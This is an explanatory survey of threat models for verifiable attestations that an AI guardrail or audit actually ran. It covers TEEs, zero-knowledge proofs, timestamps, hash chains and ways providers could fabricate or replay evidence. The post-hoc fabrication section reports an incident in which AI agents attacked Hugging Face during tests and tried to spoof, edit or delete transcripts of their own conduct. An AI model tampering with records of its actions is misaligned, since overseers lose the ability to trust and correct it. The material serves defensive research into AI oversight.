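# Threat models for verifiable attestations of AI safety properties

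## What a safety attestation is and how it is checked

A safety attestation is a statement about an AI system that comes with evidence an outsider can check. The statement might be that a model reached a given score on a safety audit, or that a filter screened a particular answer before it went out. The evidence is usually a digital signature from protected hardware, and occasionally a mathematical proof. The idea comes from computer security, where one machine may have to show what software it is running before another will send it data. Much of the work applying it to AI safety dates from 2025 and 2026 and consists of preprints, prototypes and drafts.

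For example, a nurse at a clinic might ask an AI assistant about a drug dose. The company that runs the assistant (the provider) returns an answer with a short record: "guardrail G checked this answer; verdict pass; time T". A guardrail is a program that screens what an AI system receives or produces, using either fixed rules or a second model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The provider has signed the record, so the clinic knows where it came from.

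The provider has a reason to make the record look good, because guardrails take time. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, timed one fact-checking guardrail at about 16 seconds per answer on an ordinary server, compared with about two seconds for writing the answer itself. A provider that skipped the check and signed the record anyway would avoid most of the wait, and the nurse would see the same thing on the screen. This could also happen without fraud, if someone switched the guardrail off during an update and forgot about it.

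There is some evidence that claims of this sort are sometimes false. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, cites an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services advertised as compatible with well-known models. The auditors found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints they tested failed a check on the model's identity. Because the audit concerned middlemen and model identity, it is weak evidence of how often established providers skip a guardrail.

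*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists what someone needs before relying on a label attached to an AI system. The label must be unaltered, come from its claimed author and belong to the system in question, and the reader must also trust the author. The provider's signature covers only the first two conditions. An attestation is meant to reduce how much the reader has to trust the author.

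### The building blocks

A **hash function** turns a message of any length into a short value, 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 function. The same message always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash, or to recover a message from its hash except by guessing messages and hashing each guess. The clinic can therefore check at once whether an answer matches a hash.

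A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the signed text, the check fails. To know whose public key it has, the clinic relies on a certificate, in which a third party signs the key together with its owner's name. Another party may have certified that third party's key, and so on up to a key that the clinic accepts without a certificate from anyone else, called the root of trust.

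A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or changing its memory, though attacks on TEEs exist. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are common examples. When a program loads into a TEE, the platform computes a **measurement**, which is a hash of the program's code and configuration. In **remote attestation**, the platform signs the measurement with a protected key and sends it to someone elsewhere. The program can also supply a small piece of data for the platform to include in what it signs.

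*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) explains why the extra field is important. The measurement identifies the code, and anyone who knows the code knows when it requests a signature. If it does so only after running the guardrail, a valid signature over that measurement is evidence that the guardrail ran, and the extra field can hold the result. This doesn't help a verifier who doesn't know what the measured code does.

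A **zero-knowledge proof** serves the same purpose using mathematics instead of trusted hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines the form relevant here, in which a prover convinces an auditor that it knows a secret value satisfying a public statement, without revealing the secret or making the auditor redo the computation. For the clinic, the public statement would be roughly "the model behind this published commitment, given this question, produces this answer". A commitment is a value that fixes a message without revealing it. The secret would be the model's weights, the numbers set in training. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provider that returns such a proof with each result, using a version of the DeepSeek-V3 model.

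These proofs are slow to make. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists proving times reported by developers of published systems, which range from 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word). In the two systems that give a baseline, the slowdown is ten to a thousand times. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds. In *Sable* (2026), a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it covers. In one test, the model took 1.86 seconds to read a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and write 16 more, and the proof took about a minute and a half.

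TEEs add much less overhead, though how much less depends on what runs inside. Jin and colleagues report 34% extra delay on average, but their TEE called the language models over the network instead of hosting them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, hosted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model inside the TEE and got 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. Most of that gap comes from running the model on an ordinary processor, since the same number of cores without a TEE reached only 2.04 tokens per second. Schnabl and colleagues expect a TEE that includes a graphics processor to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

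The last tool is the **transparency log**, a public record that accepts new entries and in which nobody can change old ones unnoticed. In March 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It describes log services that check a signed statement against their registration policy, enter it and return a receipt. According to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, a log stops an operator from quietly deploying a malicious version of software and hiding the fact afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software whose hash it contains.

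### Who does what

The usual names for the parties come from another IETF document, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), which sets out a common model of remote attestation. The RFC is informational and not a standard, so nobody has to comply with it.

The **attester** produces evidence about itself. The **verifier** appraises that evidence under a policy and issues a result. It uses endorsements, such as a chip maker's signed assurance that its hardware measures and signs properly, and reference values, which are typically measurements already known to be good. The **relying party** uses the result to make a decision.

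In the clinic's case, the attester would be a TEE running the guardrail, and the relying party would be the clinic. The verifier could be software on the clinic's computers or an outside service. RFC 9334 lets one entity hold any combination of roles. This is convenient for engineers, but if the provider also runs the verifier, the clinic still has to trust the provider's claims.

The same document divides an attester into an environment that collects claims and a target environment that the claims describe. The target must not be able to feed false claims to the collector, and it normally doesn't make claims about itself. The clinic's signed record breaks this rule because the provider's server that is supposed to run the guardrail also writes the record.

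The relying party also has to act on the result. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a verifier does nothing for security if nobody reads its results. The clinic might, for example, withhold any answer whose attestation fails.

### Three kinds of claim

What the clinic can learn depends on what the attestation is about.

Some claims are about **a model**. In the prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built, an auditor loads test code and a dataset into a TEE, the provider loads the model, and neither side sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that binds the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset, and the statement is then added to a transparency log. In one such test, the model produced toxic output for 2.4% of prompts. The provider can reuse an attestation while it serves the same model, but a score over hundreds of prompts doesn't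 show whether the nurse's answer is good.

Other claims are about **one response**. Examples include the clinic's record and the attestations from Jin and colleagues' prototype, which makes a new one for each user input. Guan's AEX, also a prototype, doesn't require a TEE and makes a weaker claim: an issuer signs a statement that a given request and a given output belong together. Guan says this doesn't prove which weights produced the output, or that no hidden prompt shaped it.

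Claims about **a course of action** are harder. Suppose the assistant can also send referral letters by email, and the provider claims that a clinician approved every one. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim like this until it names four things:

- the policy, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period it covers;
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each one;
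- the rule for reaching a verdict.

Zhao's teaching case, which uses invented records, starts with a firm's statement that a person approves every external email. The checkable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a named policy. One authenticated email that broke the policy contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every email in scope and that each email followed the policy. If a necessary record is missing and the auditor has found no violation, the verdict is "undecidable".

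A provider can combine these claims. In the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, each answer gets an attestation that ties together the model's hash, the audit score, the prompt and the response. The clinic would then know that an audited model produced the answer, but not whether a guardrail checked it.

### Cards, logs and certificates

Attestations are easy to confuse with older documents such as the **model card**, a short description of a model's intended use, training and test scores. The provider writes the card, and Duddu and colleagues point out that readers have to trust the provider for its contents. An attestation can carry the same accuracy figure, but the reader can check which code computed it, and on which model and data.

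An ordinary **log** is a running record that a system's operator keeps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, and that deployers protect those logs against tampering. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would show whether a given claim is true. A log can supply the material for an attestation, but on its own it shows only what the operator's software wrote down. If that software wrote "pass" without running a test, tamper protection would preserve the false entry.

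In a **certificate**, someone other than the provider vouches for a claim. A website's HTTPS certificate authenticates its domain, but not the behavior of an AI system behind it. Duddu and colleagues describe a certificate service for models at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, where a provider submits a model and the platform computes some metrics and signs the result. This works for metrics the certifier can compute, but it can't cover a dataset the provider is unable to disclose, and it can't show that a particular answer came from the certified model. Attestations still depend on certificates, because the chip maker's certificate connects a TEE's signature to a root of trust.

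### Checking one attestation

Under the design of Jin and colleagues, the clinic's provider wraps the guardrail in a program *f*, whose source code is public, and loads *f* into a TEE. The platform records the measurement *m*. The provider loads its own assistant, which stays private, only after this measurement, so *m* doesn't cover it. When the nurse's question *x* arrives, *f* runs the assistant under the guardrail and obtains the answer *r*. It then computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and the platform signs *m* and *d* together. The clinic receives *r* and the signed document, and makes three checks.

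1. **The signature chain.** The clinic follows the certificates from the signature up to the root key that the TEE's vendor publishes, Amazon in the prototype. If the chain holds, the vendor's platform signed the document and nobody has altered it since. A document that the provider typed up and signed with its own key fails here.
2. **The measurement.** The clinic compares *m* with the value it expects. It can build *f* from the public source and compute that value itself, or take it from someone it trusts. A guardrail with a single changed line has a different measurement.
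3. **The hash.** The clinic hashes the question it sent and the answer it received, and compares the result with *d*. If the provider swapped the answer after the guardrail had run, the two differ.

Jin and colleagues simulated one type of attack against each check. They modified the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification caught every case. This shows that the implementation works as designed, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle a cleverer opponent, since the checks were designed to catch these changes. Verification took about five milliseconds, so a clinic has no reason to skip it to save time.

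The second check depends on something outside the cryptography. A matching measurement means that the expected program ran, but the Trusted Computing Group observes that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit of the code. Most clinics won't read a guardrail's source code themselves, so they will rely on somebody who has.

In practice, verification is also more awkward than making three comparisons. Each TEE vendor has its own evidence format, and Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) warn in *TrustMee* that a bug in the code that reads one format can compromise verification for all of them. Their prototype runs that code in a sandbox. Bicakci (2026) adds other checks in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, which proposes a signed bundle for AI reviews of grant applications. The bundle includes a timestamp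 from an independent authority, and the verifier supplies a fresh random value so that old evidence won't pass as new.

The clinic's original record passes only the first of the same three checks. The signature verifies because the provider did sign the record. The second check can't be done because the record contains the name "G" but no measurement. The third can't be done either, because no hash connects the words "this answer" to the dose on the nurse's screen. The provider could have written the record an hour later without running anything, copied it from another patient's question a minute earlier, or run the guardrail on one machine and the assistant on another. Anyone who handles the record can also read the verdict and the time. A plain signature doesn't protect against any of this, and the sections that follow add the missing fields.

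## Who might cheat, and what the attestation must guarantee

The fields an attestation needs depend on whom the clinic has reason to distrust. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which lists who may be dishonest, what those parties can do, and what the designer assumes to be sound. Calling a scheme secure means little without a threat model, since no scheme is secure against an attacker who can do everything.

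*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) gives an example threat model for signed records of what an AI agent did. The attacker can write any record, ask a security chip to sign evidence, and store and resend earlier evidence, but it can't extract the chip's private key. This leaves three attacks, each of which needs its own defence: swapping the recorded outcome under a valid signature, altering the signed evidence, and presenting old evidence as current.

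A threat model can go wrong by omitting a guarantee that the attestation needs to provide. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied schemes in which a provider proves in zero knowledge that its model meets some standard on an auditor's dataset. Some of these schemes don't require the provider to commit to its model before seeing the dataset. In one experiment, a provider with advance access built a model that scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on new data of the same kind, even though the cryptography worked as intended. Luck and colleagues found that six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

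### The possible cheats

The provider is the most obvious party to suspect, and it could do more than skip the guardrail. Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, who developed the auditing protocol CommitLLM, describe a provider that might run different weights from the ones it advertises, change the method for choosing each word, or edit the response afterwards. A provider might also try to deny giving an answer that harmed a patient. Duddu and colleagues count this as an attack, and their attestations tie each output to its input partly to prevent it. Jin and colleagues also include a provider that has misconfigured its guardrail by mistake, which the clinic can't tell from fraud.

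Many providers rent their machines, which puts a cloud operator in control of the hardware. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hostile operator that can read and change any memory or disk outside the TEE, choose which program the TEE loads, and alter a dataset after the system measures it but before the system uses it.

A network attacker sits between the nurse and the assistant. Guan describes one who attaches a stale or unrelated attestation to a response, or silently rewrites the request on its way to the model. Chat services also tend to send long answers a few words at a time, so an attacker who cuts the stream short could deliver the dose but drop the warning about kidney disease that follows it.

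In an audit, the auditor may want the model's weights, which are valuable, and the provider may want the auditor's test questions so that it can train on them. Schnabl and colleagues assume that neither side trusts the other. They run the auditor's code in a sandbox inside the TEE and release only one aggregate result. Luck and colleagues make the milder assumption that the auditor is "honest-but-curious", meaning it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. They chose this assumption for simplicity, and say their privacy proof extends to a malicious auditor if the underlying proof system does.

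Whoever checks the attestation may also be curious about what the records contain. The clinic might send its records to an outside verification service, or to a regulator after a complaint, and neither necessarily has a legitimate reason to know which drug the nurse asked about.

In a 2026 Internet-Draft on attestation receipts, an individual proposal to the IETF, Chueayen discusses attackers who forge receipts years later. Someone who steals a signing key in 2030 can sign a receipt dated 2026, and the receipt format gives a reader no way to tell it from a real one. The draft leaves the remedy to outside mechanisms such as a public log of issued receipts.

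For the third list, Sadri Sinaki and colleagues name five things, at least one of which must fail before their verifier accepts a false claim: the TEE, the cryptography, the certificate system, the freshness mechanism, or the policy for judging the evidence. Schnabl and colleagues suggest spreading trust across several vendors by running the same audit on each vendor's TEE, so that readers can decide later which attestation to believe. This makes a false score harder to pass off, but it also makes the weights easier to steal, because breaking any one TEE is enough to leak them.

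### Four guarantees, stated as games

Cryptographers define a guarantee as a game whose rules specify what the attacker may see and do, and what counts as winning. The guarantee holds if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning. "Negligible" means that as the security parameter λ (roughly, the length of the keys) grows, the chance eventually falls below 1/λ^k for every fixed power *k*.

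To see how the games differ, suppose the clinic's record now comes from a TEE. The signature covers the guardrail's measurement, the model's hash, a commitment to the question and answer, and a random number the clinic sent with the question. Each of the four guarantees below can fail while the other three hold.

**Unforgeability.** The attacker gets the public key and may have the attester process as many questions as it likes, keeping all the records. It wins if it produces a record that the verifier accepts but the attester never made. A provider that had stolen the TEE's private key could easily win without running the guardrail. It could write a record with the nurse's real question, the real answer and the clinic's random number, and the record would reveal nothing to outsiders.

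This game is about who made the record, but a genuine record can still be false. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a prototype that issues signed receipts for policy decisions. According to the paper, the signatures show that a trusted key signed a statement, but without a trusted measurement or a proof of the computation, they don't show that the model or the policy code ran correctly.

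**Binding.** The attacker starts with a genuine record, which the attester made for one combination of model, check, input and output. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts that record for a combination that differs in any of the four. Suppose the clinic's record covered the question but not the answer. The guardrail could approve an answer of 5 mg, and the provider could change it to 50 mg before sending it. The clinic would then receive a genuine, fresh and discreet record, but the check it describes was on the 5 mg answer.

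Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, put a bound on the attacker's chances in a game of this type. In their scheme, an agent proves in zero knowledge that a request satisfies a policy, and the proof must not work for any other request. They argue that

Adv(binding) ≤ Adv(soundness) + Adv(collision),

where "Adv" is the attacker's probability of success. The first term on the right is the chance of getting a proof of a false statement accepted, and the second is the chance of finding two messages with the same hash. For a signed attestation, forging a signature takes the place of the first term. The bound covers only the values that the designer put into the statement, so Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández include the agent, the request, the policy version and the context separately. Without the policy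 version, for example, a proof made under last year's rules could pass under this year's. Their argument is a sketch, and they call the properties "candidate" definitions until someone supplies full proofs.

**Freshness.** The attacker has every record from earlier interactions. The attacker wins if the verifier opens a new interaction and accepts a record that the attester made before it began, or if the verifier accepts the same record for two interactions. Suppose the clinic stopped sending its random number. The nurse asks about a common drug at nine o'clock and asks the same question at ten, after the provider has switched the guardrail off. The provider resends the nine o'clock answer and record. The signature is genuine, and the hashes match because the question and answer have not changed.

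*PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol for attesting an application that communicates with a TEE, splits freshness into two conditions. The verifier must have issued the random value before it accepts the evidence, and it must not accept evidence for the same value twice. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández add a time limit. If *n* is the one-time value, *t* the timestamp and *N* the set of values already used, a proof is fresh when *n* is not in *N* and *t* falls inside an allowed window. Their bound is

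Adv(replay) ≤ Adv(soundness) + ε,

where ε is the probability that the gateway, the program that checks the proofs, fails to maintain its list or its clock properly. No cryptographic assumption makes ε small. An intruder who took over the gateway could therefore defeat freshness completely, while a proof for one request still couldn't pass for another.

**Confidentiality.** The attacker chooses two different pairs of question and answer, both of which pass the guardrail. The attester picks one pair at random and makes a record for it. The attacker sees the record and guesses which pair it describes. A blind guess is right half the time, so the guarantee holds if no realistic attacker can do more than negligibly better than that. If the record contained a plain hash of the question and answer, the attacker could hash both pairs, compare them with the record, and guess correctly every time.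 With such a hash, the clinic's record could be authentic, correctly matched and fresh, and still let an outsider test whether the nurse had asked about a particular drug.

The two pairs must agree on anything the record is meant to disclose, such as the verdict, or the attacker could win trivially. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), which concerns audits of what AI services charge for, explicitly lists the permitted leakage. Its confidentiality theorem uses a simulator, an imaginary program that receives only that leakage. If the simulator can reproduce everything the attacker sees during an audit, the audit reveals nothing else. The theorem assumes that the private evidence and the protected hardware are secure.

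### What published designs assume

Few designs aim to provide all four guarantees, and they guard against different people. The table also includes two designs that require the reader to trust whoever signs the record: Guan's AEX and *Inference Receipts* (2026), from the company Invariant Systems. *Inference Receipts* describes short records of the model, settings and output behind each AI response.

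| Design | Who may cheat | What the reader must trust | What the design leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | Provider and auditor, against each other; network attackers (A1); attackers with physical or privileged access (A2) | Amazon, as the TEE's vendor | Denial of service; theft of the model through prompts; replay protection in the protocols shown |
| Proof-of-Guardrail (Jin and colleagues) | A developer who skips or changes the guardrail | Amazon's cloud platform, and any outside AI services the program calls | Hiding the question and answer from the developer; jailbreaks of the guardrail |
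| Laminator (Duddu and colleagues) | A provider who controls everything except the TEE | The TEE's maker and outside certifiers | Facts that no computation can show, such as where data came from, unless a certifier vouches for them |
| PAL*M (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | Whoever controls the host machine; network attackers | Intel's and Nvidia's hardware | Side channels, physical attacks, denial of service |
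| AEX (Guan) | Network attackers and untrusted middlemen | The issuer | Hidden prompts; which weights ran |
| Inference receipts (*Inference Receipts*) | Anyone who alters a receipt after its creation | The emitter, normally the provider | Proof that the stated computation took place |

Schnabl and colleagues set six goals. Three are forms of binding: the attestation must identify the model's weights and code (G1), tie the result to an approved version of the audit (G2), and let users authenticate individual responses (G6). G3 is confidentiality for the weights and the audit data. G4 requires the provider and auditor to publish hashes and build steps so that others can check them, and G5 requires the system to keep nothing from one user's session to the next. None of the goals covers freshness, although Schnabl and colleagues say that real deployments need replay protection. They omit it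 from the protocols in their paper.

The second adversary, A2, can take snapshots of memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state, and infer secrets from side channels (signals such as timing). The security analysis relies on isolation and memory encryption to stop A2. Neither does much against side channels, so the defenses don't cover everything A2 is assumed to be able to do.

Chantasantitam and colleagues are more cautious. They exclude side-channel attacks, though they acknowledge that these are widespread and can leak keys, and they exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory. Within those limits, their verification is stronger than a set of tests. They modelled the protocol in Tamarin, which checks a property against every sequence of events the model permits, and confirmed that a hostile host can't forge evidence or change the inputs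 and outputs without detection. This result applies to the protocol as modelled and doesn't rule out bugs in the code or the chip.

Leaving out denial of service is less worrying, provided the clinic treats a missing attestation as a failed one. Guan's protocol lets a client mark the attestation as required, and a service that can't supply one should then return an error instead of an ordinary answer.

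### Relying on an honest emitter

*Inference Receipts* calls its trust model "honest-emitter", meaning it assumes that the party creating the record does so faithfully. This assumption excludes the cheating that concerns a nurse who suspects the provider of skipping the guardrail. Such designs are attractive because they add little overhead. The receipts need no special hardware, and in the company's experiments they added less than 0.006% to the model's running time. The experiments also detected all 1,200 attempts to tamper with receipts, but detecting tampering does not catch a provider that writes a false receipt in the first place.

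Guan concedes the same weakness in AEX. If the issuer is malicious, the attestation proves only that this issuer signed it, which Guan calls an unavoidable limitation that other attestation systems share. Every scheme does have a root of trust, but who fills that role matters, because a chip maker has little to gain by pretending that somebody else's guardrail ran, whereas the provider saves time and money by skipping it.

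An honest-emitter design can still help a user who is worried about something other than the emitter falsifying records. If the clinic buys access through a reseller, a record signed by the model's developer can expose a reseller that changes the answers. Automatic records can also reveal that a well-meaning provider forgot to switch its guardrail back on. A provider that has signed a record will also find it harder to change its account later.

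The defenders reply that outside auditors can catch an emitter who lies. *Inference Receipts* compares this to Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. Those logs work because a site's owner knows which certificates it ordered and can look for ones it didn't. Nobody outside the provider knows which model produced an answer, so an auditor would have to repeat the computation or demand a proof of it. The paper's first version, from March 2026, states that third-party auditors can detect any deviation, but the description of the May version disclaims any proof of faithful execution, any working public log service, and any guarantee that a rerun will give the same output on different hardware. For now, outside auditing is more a plan than a safeguard the clinic could use.

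Other researchers have built the audit into the design. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a commitment to its model, and with each response it sends a commitment to the model's raw scores for the possible next words. Auditors then check randomly chosen responses. According to the paper's analysis, a provider that only wants to cut costs does best to commit honestly to what its deployed model computed. It matters that the provider commits before the auditors choose. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* proves, for its billing receipts, that this order prevents a provider from giving conflicting accounts of the same call during an audit, except with negligible probability.

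Random audits are much better at catching habitual cheating than a single lie. If auditors check 1% of answers and always recognise a cheat, they have a 95% chance of catching a provider that skips the guardrail 300 times (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but only a 1% chance if it does so once. Even then, they would find out only after the nurse had acted on the answer. Audits may be enough for a regulator, who cares about the provider's general conduct, but they do little to protect the nurse's patient.

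Alternatively, the emitter can run inside a TEE, so that the provider no longer controls what it signs. Tsyrulnikov proposes such a receipt in another individual Internet-Draft. The receipt ties the model's identity to hashes of the input and output, and the draft states that the receipt is evidence, not a verdict. The verifier must first check the TEE's own attestation, because otherwise it has no reason to believe that the signing key belongs to a TEE.

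## Post-hoc fabrication: evidence made after the event

Suppose that at 09:00 on 3 March the nurse asks about a dose while the provider's guardrail is off. The patient reacts badly, and on 10 March the clinic complains and asks for the safety record, which the provider doesn't have. On 11 March an employee finds the exchange in the chat history, hashes the question and answer, writes "guardrail G checked this answer; verdict pass; 3 March, 09:00", and signs the record with the company's key.

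The signature verifies because the employee made it with the real key. This isn't forgery, which means producing a signature without the key. But the signed statement is false, because no guardrail ran, and the employee made it after the event, on 11 March. This is post-hoc fabrication, in which someone makes evidence after an event and presents it as evidence from the time.

A record can also have only one of these faults. If the provider's server had written "pass" at nine o'clock without running the guardrail, the record would be false but on time. If the employee had run the guardrail on the old answer on 11 March and backdated the result, the verdict would be genuine, but the check would have come eight days too late to protect the patient. Most defences address only lateness or only falsity, so the clinic usually needs both kinds.

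### What a signed receipt proves

One proposed format changed its wording on this point in the summer of 2026. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) specifies a signed receipt for a decision to pass a request to a language model or block it. It is an individual Internet-Draft, so the IETF has not endorsed it and it expires after six months. Each receipt contains a hash of the request, the model's name, the outcome, the policies applied and a time.

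According to the July abstract, someone who doesn't trust the issuer's systems can still verify "what was decided". In the August version, that person can verify only "what the issuer's signing key attested was decided". Chueayen also corrected the July text's claim that the key holder attests to the receipt's contents "at the stated timestamp". In the August text, Chueayen notes that the issuer chooses the timestamp, so a valid receipt shows that the issuer signed the stated time but doesn't prove when it signed.

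The August wording is the accurate one, and it would have been accurate in July too, because both versions use the same signature scheme. The employee's record, put into this format, would pass under either version, because the verifier checks the layout, the key and the signature, and accepts any properly formatted date. The August draft relies on outside help, such as a witness or a timestamping authority, for evidence of when a receipt existed, as it does for stolen keys.

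An AI agent, as well as the provider, may be able to fabricate evidence if it can reach the records of its own conduct. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal security tests. The investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts, and limited demonstrations in which spoofing a tool call succeeded. Brömme argues that evidence about agents shouldn't depend entirely on records they can influence.

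### Two bounds on time

To show that a record wasn't made after the event, the provider can send its hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. RFC 3161, an IETF specification, defines a format for this. If the service signs at 09:01 on 3 March, the record existed by 09:01, and the provider can't change it later without changing the hash.

This is only an upper bound. Brömme notes that the hash existed no later than the stamp, which needn't be when the event took place. For a lower bound, the record has to contain a value that nobody could have predicted, such as a random number that the clinic sends with its question. The record can't be older than the number, just as a photograph of someone holding a newspaper can't be older than the newspaper. If the clinic releases its number at time *t*₀, the provider finishes the record at time *t*, and the service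 stamps it at time *T*, then

*t*₀ ≤ *t* ≤ *T*.

The clinic learns *t*₀ and *T* but never *t* itself.

Either bound alone leaves the provider room to cheat. If the record contains the clinic's random number but no timestamp, the employee can still fabricate it on 11 March, because the provider received the number on 3 March and presumably kept it. If the record has a timestamp but no random number, the provider can write a "pass" for a common question in February, get it timestamped, and hold it until somebody asks. If the record has both, with *t*₀ at 09:00 and *T* at 09:01, the provider has one minute to make it.

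A clinic that receives the record along with the answer knows the record existed on 3 March, so it needs a timestamp only to convince someone else, such as a regulator who suspects that the clinic and the provider agreed on a record afterwards. The timestamp is more important when the provider keeps the records and shows them on request. Even then, a missing timestamp is evidence against the provider only if the provider had committed to timestamping every record.

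The length of the window depends on how often the provider sends out hashes. Brömme suggests timestamping routine events in batches to save money, and timestamping high-impact events, such as human approvals, immediately. A provider that timestamped one batch each night would have until the evening to fabricate the morning's records. Brömme's preferred timestamp is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. In that case, *T* is the time at which the entry becomes part of the chain and, where applicable, final. Fees and delays may also put entries in a different order from the events they record.

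Timestamps have another weakness if the timestamping service sees only hashes. When an exchange takes place, the provider could stamp two records of it, one marked "pass" and one marked "fail", and later produce whichever suited it. To prevent this, the parties need a rule that allows only one record per interaction, and a log in which outsiders can see violations.

None of this helps against a false record made on time. A server that writes "pass" at 09:00:01 without running the guardrail can include the clinic's number and get the record stamped within the minute. Brömme, who proposes an architecture but doesn't test it, acknowledges that a compromised system could suppress what really happened and anchor a harmless record instead.

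### Who can rewrite a log

Many systems protect their records with a **hash chain**, in which every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the value stored in the next entry. To test a software library that works this way, Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, edited, reordered, deleted and inserted entries, 500 times each. Verification caught all 2,000 changes. Nakrani says this result follows from the construction, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code has no obvious bugs.

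The tests left the rest of the chain as it was, but anyone who controls the storage can change an entry and then recompute every hash after it, as Nakrani also points out. In a log of 100,000 entries, the library took about 39 microseconds to record each one, so rebuilding the whole log would take about four seconds. The employee could insert the false record among the entries for 3 March, rebuild the chain, and give the clinic a log that passes verification. Signing each entry wouldn't prevent this, because the provider holds the signing key.

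A hash chain therefore stops people who can alter entries but can't replace the whole log. It stops the log's owner only if someone else holds a **checkpoint**, a copy of the latest hash from some earlier date. If the clinic had saved the hash from the evening of 9 March, the rebuilt chain wouldn't match it. Zhao likewise says that without a checkpoint in outside hands, an auditor can't rule out that someone rewrote a signed log, even if it verifies.

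**Forward-secure keys**, which Bellare and Yee introduced for audit logs in the 1990s, protect existing entries from an intruder who breaks in later. In the simplest version, the system replaces its key at the end of each day with a hash of that key, *k*₂ = Hash(*k*₁), and deletes the old one. Computing the old key from the new one is infeasible, so an intruder who finds the key for 11 March can't use it to authenticate an entry for 3 March. The same method would limit the damage in Chueayen's example of a key stolen years after it signed the receipts.

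Key deletion does not protect against a logger that is dishonest from the start. The provider is supposed to delete each key, but it can keep a copy of the first one and compute all the others from it at any time. The clinic cannot check whether the provider deleted the keys.

Timestamping services could cheat too, for instance by backdating a stamp for a good customer. Haber and Stornetta addressed this in 1991 with **linked timestamps**. Each stamp includes a hash that depends on the stamps before it, and customers keep their own copies. To insert a stamp for 3 March after the fact, the service would have to alter later stamps that it no longer controls. The links also give a lower bound on when a stamp was made, because the service couldn't have known in advance what earlier customers would submit.

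In a **transparency log with witnesses**, the operator regularly publishes a signed summary of all the entries so far, and independent witnesses check that each summary extends the last one before adding their own signatures. The operator would need help from enough witnesses to satisfy both the clinic and a regulator if it wanted to insert a backdated entry for 3 March or show the two different histories. This is the strongest of the logging defences against a dishonest operator, but witnesses check only how the log grew, so they will sign a summary containing a false "pass" if the provider submits it promptly.

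### Recording before acting

Records can also go missing without any dishonesty. If a system acts before it writes to its log, a crash between those steps leaves an action with no record, and somebody may later feel justified in filling the gap. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) presents a prototype that writes to the log first. When an AI agent proposes an action such as a payment, the prototype stores the proposal, the verdict on it and any human approval in a signed, hash-chained log before the action is carried out.

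If the clinic's provider worked this way, the nurse wouldn't receive an answer until the log contained the guardrail's verdict. With the guardrail off, there would be no verdict, so the answer wouldn't go out. The provider could no longer claim that its server crashed before it could save the record. This assumes that answers can't reach the nurse by another route. Janus itself holds back the action only when the agent reaches its tools through Janus's gateway. If a program uses the accompanying software kit instead, Janus relies on it to wait.

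Arslan's tests include 225 forced crashes, which are relevant to lost records but not to a dishonest operator. Arslan lists a key holder who writes "a consistent false history" among the threats that Janus doesn't cover. Janus implements neither of the usual remedies, witnesses and public anchoring of the log. An auditor can still compare the log with a checkpoint obtained separately.

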